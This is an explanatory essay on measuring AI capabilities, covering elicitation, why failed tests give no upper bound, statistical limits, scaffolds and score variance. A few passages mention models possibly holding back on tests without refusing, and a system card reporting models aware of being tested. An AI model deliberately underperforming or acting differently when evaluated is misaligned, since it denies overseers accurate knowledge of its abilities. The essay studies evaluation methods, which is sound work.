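# Measuring the limits of AI models, and the analogy with IQ testing

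## What it means to measure what a model can do

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program predicts large quantities of human writing well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Abilities such as answering questions in Farsi or spotting a mistake in a spreadsheet come out of this training, without a programmer writing rules for them. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a briefing from a European think tank, therefore describes models as "grown, not built". Even the people who trained a model have to test it, by setting it tasks and looking at the answers, to learn what it can do. Researchers cannot yet work this out from a large model's parameters, the way an engineer can tell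 from a pocket calculator's circuit diagram which sums it will handle.

Evaluators, the people who test models, want to find the line between the tasks a model can do and the tasks it cannot. They also want a second team, or the same team a week later, to find that line in the same place. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem in people for more than a century. Using psychometrics, the science behind IQ tests, they infer a person's general ability from scores on many small tasks, and some AI researchers propose to borrow these methods. This raises the questions of whether anyone can measure a model's limits consistently and whether IQ testing shows how to do it.

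Developers need to know what a new model can do when they decide whether to release it. Regulators need to know because the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission explains, ties "systemic risk" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Buyers need to know too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports.

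### Five ways to read a failure

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests for language models. One group of tests asked models to exploit a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. The model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would make the program print a score unreachable in normal use. A full solution earned 1.0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Meta's researchers concluded that language models needed to improve further before they would disrupt this kind of work.

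Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. They ran the tasks again, first with the original prompt (the text that the model receives) and then in a set-up that allowed written reasoning and up to sixteen steps. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program while it runs), and it checked every proposed solution automatically. The table shows the average scores they reported on the buffer-overflow tasks.

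| Conditions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| With tools, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| With tools, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| With tools, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

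A reported failure can have several possible explanations. One is bad luck, because a model's output varies from run to run. On the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty, though the extra points all came from partial solutions.

A model may also fail because the evaluator's prompt was poor. The original prompt did not mention that the program contained a memory fault to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, over twenty attempts with tools rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

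The model may also have lacked a tool. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose from 0.02 to 0.71 when it was given a debugger, room to reason and a chance to revise. This suggests that the missing tool mattered, but the experiment does not separate the debugger's effect from those of the other two changes.

Another possibility is that the model did not try. Developers train models to refuse some requests, probably including requests for a working exploit, and a refusal scores zero even if the model could have written one. A model might also hold back on a test without refusing openly. To guard against this, the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires test methods that minimise deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

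Finally, the model may lack the ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closest example, still scoring 0.21 after twenty attempts with every tool, but even that is not conclusive. Glazunov and Brand expected their extra sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo as well, and they noted that smaller models have trouble operating the tools, which is a different weakness from not understanding the fault.

These scores are now out of date. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding faults. Successes now need as much interpretation as failures did. The number of serious faults recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but the search programme included up to $100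 million in credits for running the model. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

### Performance and capability

Performance is what a model did in a test, and capability is what it can do with a stated set of prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.02 is a fact about its performance, whereas saying it can exploit simple buffer overflows, given a debugger, sixteen steps and ten attempts, is a claim about its capability.

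The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in 1965 separated a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from its use on a particular occasion (performance). Performance can overstate competence, as when a student passes by cheating, or understate it, as when a student who knows the material panics and fails. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models and observes that researchers often question whether a good result shows competence but rarely question whether a bad result shows a lack of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may fail to reply in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong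 one.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) answer that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether a model is an agent. "Reliably" rules out luck, since a program that picks text at random has some chance of producing any correct answer, but that doesn't give it an ability. Harding and Sharadin also want to exclude answers that are right by coincidence. For example, a model instructed to reply 57 to every question will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding them. In practice, the worry is that a model whose training data included the test questions can repeat the answers from memory.

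Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". This view has some merit, since a program does not get tired or nervous. But it is hard to reconcile with the Project Zero scores, where the same model went from 0.02 to 0.71 with no further training. One could reply that a model with a debugger is a different system from the model alone, and Harding and Sharadin themselves accept that very elaborate surrounding software can amount to a new model. In practice, it is enough to state the conditions along with the capability, so that readers know which system the claim is about.

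### Where the boundary runs

A model's capability boundary separates the tasks it can do under stated conditions from those it cannot. With tools and ten attempts, GPT-4 Turbo could do all the buffer-overflow tasks in one collection, but it scored 0.69 on the collection's memory-corruption tasks, some of which lay outside its boundary.

Drawing a line between what a model can and cannot do is a simplification. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines ability in terms of P(q), the probability that a model produces a correct solution to task q. For some tasks P(q) is negligible, and for others it exceeds a margin δ, large enough that the model will solve them reliably within a finite computing budget. Between these are tasks that the model solves occasionally, and where an evaluator draws the line among them is partly a choice. If P(q) = 0.05, the model nearly always fails on a single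 attempt, but it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. An attacker who can easily check each result would consider that task within reach, but a hospital that needs the first answer to be right would not.

Another way to look for a model's limits is to change a task gradually. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that generates families of reasoning problems, varying their size, wording and amount of distracting detail to look for where accuracy drops. Changing the vocabulary alone changed the models' ranking.

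A model's score also depends on its budget of tokens, the fragments of text in which evaluators count its work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model in its tests completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model that failed with a smaller budget might only have been stopped too early. AISI therefore treats capability as a curve that rises with the budget, and advises evaluators to report that curve.

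### Elicitation, benchmarks and saturation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing power or further training. The sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for a vulnerability was elicitation in its simplest form. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists more laborious techniques, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved results about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

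More elicitation does not always give a more accurate measurement. An evaluator who tries hundreds of prompts and keeps whichever happens to suit the test questions will overstate what the model can do elsewhere. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, therefore recommends tuning prompts on one part of the questions and reporting results on another part that nobody looked at during tuning. How much elicitation to do also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Under the EU code, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, developers' elicitation should match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the developers expect people to use the model. A failure is generally weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a success, because a technique that nobody tried might have raised the score.

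A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. In the CyberSecEval 2 memory-corruption tasks, for example, a model succeeds if it crashes the program. Benchmarks are convenient because different teams can run the same test without each defining what counts as finding a fault. However, Harding and Sharadin point out that the tasks in the set may differ from the tasks that matter once the model is in use.

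Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Many of the security benchmarks on which people first compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason the two looked alike; newer, harder benchmarks put Mythos Preview clearly ahead. AISI had the same problem with its own security tasks. Both models succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks, which represented up to 12 hours of human work, so AISI could not tell how much longer the tasks would have to be before the models' success rates started to drop.

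### Reliability and validity

A benchmark score looks like a reading from an instrument. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that it is an inference, which rests on assumptions that evaluators seldom state. The commonest of these come from classical test theory, the oldest part of psychometrics, which treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

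φ = θ + ε

The theory assumes that the error is zero on average and unrelated to the true score. If so, the errors cancel out over many repetitions and the average score approaches θ.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tasks was 0.05, but Glazunov and Brand got less than half that, 0.02, with the same prompt. Repetition would even out such differences. It would not correct for a prompt that leaves out something the model needs, because such a prompt pushes the score in the same direction on every run. Jo and Wilson's main objection to applying the theory of human testing to models unchanged is that much of the variation in models' scores is systematic in this way.

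Models also differ in how dependably they succeed, which an average score does not show. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares two of Meta's small models, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their average scores were within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on the measure of dependable success and 9.3 points lower on the measure of breadth.

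Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what a score is taken to mean. In the memory-corruption tasks in CyberSecEval 2, for example, the model has to make a program crash, and a crash is taken to mean that it found the memory fault. Glazunov and Brand noticed that several of the programs contained a routine that stopped with an error when it met a character other than a letter or a digit, so an input with a stray punctuation mark could pass without triggering the memory fault. After they removed that check, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts with tools fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Repeating the original test would not have exposed the problem, because the easy crash works every time. The repaired test still supports only a narrow claim, because every program in it contains a fault that the model can always reach by typing an input, whereas a security researcher facing a large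 piece of software has to work out where to look and what an attacker could control.

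## Why tests cannot show what a model is unable to do

Developers often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They test it on related tasks and, if it fails, treat the failures as evidence that it is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this inference is unsound. Successes give a lower bound on what a model can do, but failures do not give an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing would not solve the problem as long as evaluators judge models only by their behaviour.

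### One success and many failures

A model can do a task if at least one way of asking, within the stated conditions, gets it to succeed. One success proves this, as when a model writes an exploit that works. But a single failure can't prove that the model is unable to do the task, because that would mean every way of asking under those conditions fails.

A success can still mislead if the model memorised the answer, or if the scoring had a loophole like the stray punctuation mark in CyberSecEval 2. A single success is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed again. But a genuine success, even a lucky one, refutes the claim that the model always fails.

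A failed test shows only that the model did not succeed on that occasion with one prompt, one set of tools and one computing budget. Barnett and Thiergart cite the Project Zero experiment as an example. An evaluator who had stopped after the original buffer-overflow test would have wrongly reported that GPT-4 Turbo could not do the task.

Evaluators cannot try every way of asking a model to do a task. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible prompts of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the prompts that anyone could run. Evaluators also have to choose tools, a computing budget and perhaps some further training, and the technique that would have worked may not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell how close they have come to the best possible result. Models can also learn from material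 in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at each part of a task might manage the whole task once someone supplies the missing instructions.

Human experience is an unreliable guide to which approaches are worth trying. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts might do worse than one using a strategy better suited to its own strengths.

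The argument can be put in one line. Let E be all the set-ups that the stated conditions allow, T the ones that the evaluator has tried, and s(e) the model's true average score with set-up e. Then

max s(e) over T ≤ sup s(e) over E

where "sup" means the least upper limit of the scores. Trying another set-up can raise the left-hand side or leave it where it was. The scores themselves do not show how far it still is from the right-hand side.

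Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity collection will probably do about as well on other questions from that collection, but real attacks are not drawn from it. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model may do much better in the real world, where it can use approaches that the test did not allow. They conclude that safeguards must cover more than the abilities a model has demonstrated, though nobody can say how much more.

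### A hundred failures in a row

Evaluators can calculate an upper limit if they hold the conditions fixed. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times with the same prompt and set-up, each attempt is independent of the others, and all of them fail. If the probability of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

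If a model fails a task in all of 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at most about 3%. If the rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a success. The rate may be much lower, or zero.

A limit of 3% still allows many successes. At a 3% success rate, a million uses would produce about 30,000 successes, and an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how the limit falls as the number of failures grows.

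| Failures without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Expected successes in a million uses, at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To rule out a success rate above one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million failures in a row. The attempts also have to be independent. If the model's settings make it give the same answer every time, 100 attempts provide no more evidence than one.

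The limit applies only to the prompt and set-up that the evaluator used, because changing either can change a model's success rate. A limit calculated from runs of Meta's original prompt would have been correct for that prompt, but it would not have applied to GPT-4 Turbo with a debugger. Whenever someone finds a better prompt or adds a tool, the evaluator has to calculate a new limit from new runs.

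Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a second try that went much better than the first. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This is an 1859 conjecture that the zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. The employee told it to try again and sent messages such as "keep going". About 60 copies of the model then worked together for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

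If the 650 ideas had been independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate would have been about 0.5% per idea. That figure would have been a poor guide to the second session, which was organised differently and went deeper. Strictly speaking, Claude still failed at the task, because it did not prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism about making progress. There was no comparable session without the encouragement, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the additional work.

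### What the evaluator can tell apart

Evaluators also have to judge the replies, which limits what a test can show even if they ask the best possible questions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses this limit by comparing the distinctions an evaluator can draw with those a model can draw.

Suppose a marker can tell Portuguese from Spanish but cannot tell European Portuguese from Brazilian Portuguese. The marker sends sentences to a model, asks it to repeat each one, and accepts any reply that the marker cannot tell from the original. A model that cannot tell a Portuguese sentence from a Spanish one must give the same reply to both, so it gets at least one wrong. A model that draws all the marker's distinctions can pass, whether or not it can also tell the two varieties of Portuguese apart, so the marker cannot detect that extra skill.

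Mahran calls this the echo test. Π_A is the grouping that puts together inputs evaluator A cannot tell apart, and Π_B is the corresponding grouping for model B. If B passes the test on every input, each of B's groups lies inside one of A's, so B draws every distinction that A draws, but the test does not show whether B draws more. Mahran proves that no other test A can grade would reveal more about B's distinctions. Asking the model in more ways would not help, but a marker who knew both varieties of Portuguese could learn more.

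The proof depends on several assumptions. The model's reply must depend only on what it perceives in the current input, so it cannot remember earlier questions. The evaluator must try every input the claim covers and be able to read replies in the same way as inputs. For each group of inputs that the evaluator cannot tell apart, the model must be able to give some reply that belongs to that group. A failure proves that the model cannot make some distinction only if we also assume that the model knows what the evaluator can distinguish and passes whenever it can. IQ testers similarly assume that people try their best.

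No evaluator can try every input to a large language model, so real tests establish less than the theorem allows. The theorem also concerns only whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is one part of capability. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without being able to do anything else. A model must tell apart two questions with different answers to get both right, but it may do so and still get both wrong. Mahran therefore gives a separate reason to doubt upper bounds but does not prove Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion for capability as a whole.

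Models may also recognise tests or underperform in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words.

### An ability found after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Its system card, the developer's document describing the model and its tests, included mathematics tests such as RiemannBench, ArxivMath and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. About six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Fable.

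The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a rule stretches space by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output. In the counterexample, the factor is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

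The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can check the counterexample quickly, but finding it by brute force looks highly unlikely. A rule of this size would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once for the factor to be constant. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software. This one success is therefore enough to show that Fable, with help from a mathematician, could refute a famous conjecture, and luck is not a convincing explanation.

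It is unclear whether outside users discovered something here that the developer had missed. Alpöge works for the developer and has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago who was not part of the company, suggested the question. Roytburg does not establish what Anthropic already knew about the model's abilities, and Alpöge did not respond to a request for comment. Still, the public learned of this ability because a specialist put a particular question to the model. A good result on olympiad problems, which have known solutions, would not have shown that Fable could settle a question that had been open for 87 years. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered, since Anthropic later disclosed that it contained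 encouragement similar to that in the Riemann session.

### Upper limits under declared assumptions

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and they can defend an upper limit on its abilities if they state what that limit assumes. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that regulators should require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. It identifies three main assumptions behind the claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability.

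- The evaluators have thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous task. A failure is informative only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the test task. For example, a model that cannot find a memory fault by reading source code might still find it by running the program on thousands of random inputs.
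- The evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately.

The methods developers commonly use all rely on some version of these assumptions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, describes three. In a relative assessment, the developer shows that a new model scores consistently lower on a benchmark than an older model already considered safe by the developer. This assumes that the benchmark tracks the dangerous ability and that the evaluators elicited both models' abilities equally well. In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests a skill that experts think an attacker would need, such as laboratory technique. This assumes that the experts are right and that attackers have no way around the bottleneck. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a large part of a harmful task, in a safe form, with and without the model's help. This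 method relies less on the experts' choice of bottleneck, but the simulation must be realistic and have enough participants to detect a difference.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show how much an upper limit can depend on such an assumption. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects, ŷ, as the estimate of the model's true level, y_t. The tests never detect more than the model can do, but they may miss some of it. How much they miss depends on their sensitivity r(u) at each level u. The probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

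F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant r, the probability of underestimating the model by at least d units is e^(−rd). This falls to 5% when d is about 3/r, so the evaluator could report ŷ + 3/r as a 95% upper limit. For the same test results, that limit is 1.5 units above the highest level detected if r = 2, and 6 units above it if r = 0.5. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. If no tests cover some range of the scale, r is zero there and the estimate will not reflect any progress the model makes within it.

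Evaluators could also measure how a model's score rises with the effort they spend on elicitation, and project the curve to ten or a hundred times as much effort. The projection gives a range of likely abilities, as long as no new technique breaks the trend.

### Limits relative to likely users

Developers can also ask a narrower question about what a particular group of people could get a model to do. Redwood Research describes a way to answer it using a red team, a group of testers who act as malicious users. If the testers are at least as capable as those users and cannot get the model to cause harm, the users probably cannot either. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled. Comparing the labour and skills of two groups is much easier than finding the limit of what a model could ever do.

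Developers can also give evaluators advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the means to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk from human misuse this way. They think current evaluations fall short, because evaluators are very likely to overlook important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability. Showing that a red team matches a hostile state is especially hard, because the state's abilities are secret.

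The comparison holds only while the model and the way people use it stay the same, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as elicitation methods improve. This works if the developer keeps the model on secure servers and can respond to new test results. Once the developer publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, other people can apply any technique researchers later invent, and a red team cannot reproduce the work of the whole research community in advance.

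A large red team may also lack the right specialist. A hundred generalist contractors might never have asked Fable about the Jacobian conjecture, or known how to pursue the question. A limit based on what users can get a model to do also does not cover a model that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

### Inner and outer bounds

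In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) proves that evaluators could in principle place increasingly tight upper and lower bounds on a system's capability, if the problem is small enough. The evaluators first fix a finite list of situations, a finite list of possible actions and a computing budget. A decision rule gives the probability of each action in each situation. The system's capability C is the set of rules it can carry out within the budget, together with mixtures of those rules.

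The rules that evaluators have already got the system to follow, and mixtures of them, form an inner bound I. To find an outer bound P, the evaluators apply many different scoring schemes, which Liu calls probes, and estimate the best score that the system could reach on each. Any rule that would score better must lie outside C, so each probe eliminates some possibilities. The system's capability then lies between the two bounds:

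I ⊆ C ⊆ P

If the bounds are close together, the evaluators know almost exactly how well the system could do in these situations, even under scoring schemes they never tried.

However, evaluators can estimate the best score the system could reach only if they have already elicited nearly its best performance on every probe. Liu's guarantee assumes that they have come within a known margin of that performance, and Barnett and Thiergart say nobody has a principled way to check this. The theorem is still useful because it turns an assumption about the probes into a limit on how well the system could do on other tasks in the same situations.

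The number of probes also grows very quickly. With three situations, two possible actions in each and a permitted distance of 0.1 between C and its outer bound, Liu's formula guarantees that about 970,000 probes are enough. With ten situations, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10²². Fewer might be enough, but Liu also proves a minimum number, which rises steeply as evaluators demand more precision.

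Open-ended use is even harder to test. Liu shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, the worst-case error after n probes is half the share of use that falls outside the n most common situations. If those situations make up 80% of use, the error is 0.1, compared with 0.5 before any testing. If no situation recurs exactly, as may be true of long conversations, the error stays at 0.5 however many probes evaluators run. Liu's worst case allows a model to behave in unrelated ways in similar situations. Evaluators can set tighter limits by assuming that similar tasks produce similar results, but they must also justify that assumption.

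## Why the same model gets different results

Evaluators who repeat a test often get a different score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 requests from simulated shop customers. In a second run with identical settings, it completed 13. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, was zero both times.

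Some of this disagreement is due to chance, and some comes from evaluators' choices of wording, software, computing budget, model version and grading. Evaluators may also disagree because they are measuring different quantities and calling all of them the model's capability.

### Best, average and consistent performance

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. It scores 90% on one try. If one success in ten attempts is enough, it passes almost every time. If all ten attempts must succeed, it passes only about 35% of the time. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. If p is the probability of success on one attempt,

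pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

These quantities put the capability boundary in different places. If a task counts as within the boundary when the model has at least an even chance of meeting the required standard, then p must be at least 50% on a single attempt. When one success in ten attempts is enough, p only has to be about 7%, and when all ten must succeed, it has to be at least about 93%. A shop that lets a model issue refunds unattended, for example, needs it to be right every time. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about which tasks a model can do without either being wrong.

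Evaluators cannot work out a model's best and consistent scores from its average score on a benchmark. A model that averages 90% might succeed nine times out of ten on every task, or it might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth. In the second case, its best, average and consistent scores are all 90%. Evaluators have to repeat each task to distinguish between these cases.

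Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They began with questions that at least one model in a small panel had got wrong, and wrote variants of each by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They then dropped a question and its variants if fewer than three out of four people had solved the original with pen and paper. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

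The main measure of consistency is strict because it requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six averages 83% on it, but if you draw four of those six answers at random, the chance that all four are right is only a third. The table gives the scores of six of the models at their highest tested settings.

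| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some of this drop is expected because a model has 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra had been equally likely to miss every question, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it made most of its errors on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half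 from questions that it got right only some of the time. These inconsistent answers make the results differ from one run of the test to the next.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which makes the selection less unfair to them. The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to repeat a question or try its variants.

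### Wording

In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the twelve best models made any error, the model made all its errors on one question and answered the other three correctly every time. The four questions in a family test the same skill, so a model without that skill should have failed most of them. Many models also failed the same question. In one family about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed one question at least once. The models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that question, and 11 of 324 attempts at the other three combined. An evaluator who had written only the difficult question would have concluded that most of these models could not do the task.

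Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. Jo and Wilson point out that the same people, or the same automated procedure, usually write all of a benchmark's questions, so the questions share a style. If a model handles that style badly, adding more questions in the same style will not cancel the error. Evaluators can test several wordings of each question, but they still have to decide which wordings count as natural. Translating a question can also change its difficulty.

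### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that lets a model work as an agent. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, and controls when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software-engineering tasks, with a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This 9.5-point gap is larger than the 2 to 4 points that researchers often present as an advance in the model itself.

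Small experiments cannot easily separate the scaffold's effect from luck. In the simulated shop, switching between four scaffolds changed a model's result by up to four tasks out of 15. But an identical rerun changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by two tasks, so some of that difference may have been chance.

Scaffolds also affect how a model approaches a task. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's image-reading rate on CORE-Bench was 3% with Claude Code and 62% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its total score, so two set-ups with the same total may have different limits.

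A specialised scaffold does not always help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which are the lengths of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appeared to outperform METR's default scaffolds. This is consistent with the SWE-bench Pro result, because the tasks were different and Claude Code was compared with a different scaffold. But it means that Claude Code can't be expected to add ten points in general.

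*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing models with several scaffolds when comparing them. A buyer who will use one combination of model and scaffold can test that combination and treat the scaffold as part of the product.

### Computing budget

A model's score can depend on how much computing it uses. AISI's simulated network attack is an extreme case, since no model completed it on a small token budget. Scores on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also depend on computing, though on a smaller scale. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they write for themselves before answering. When Kelly and colleagues raised this setting from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families that the model answered with complete consistency rose from 55% to 98%. For visual families, the share rose only from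 67% to 70%.

The budget can also change which model looks better. At their highest settings, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Neon on consistency by 92.4% to 85.8%, but at the "low" setting, Neon won by 86.8% to 74.3%. Setting every model to "low" does not give them equal budgets, since Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens at that setting and Astra used 14. Providers count tokens differently, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

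### Model version and the lag in published studies

Models with similar version numbers can perform very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 49.7% of the families in *Humanity's First Exam* with complete consistency, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 73.7%. Providers can also replace a model without changing the name users request. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Kelly and colleagues left the older model out because they noticed the change; otherwise, they would have published the newer model's score under the older model's name.

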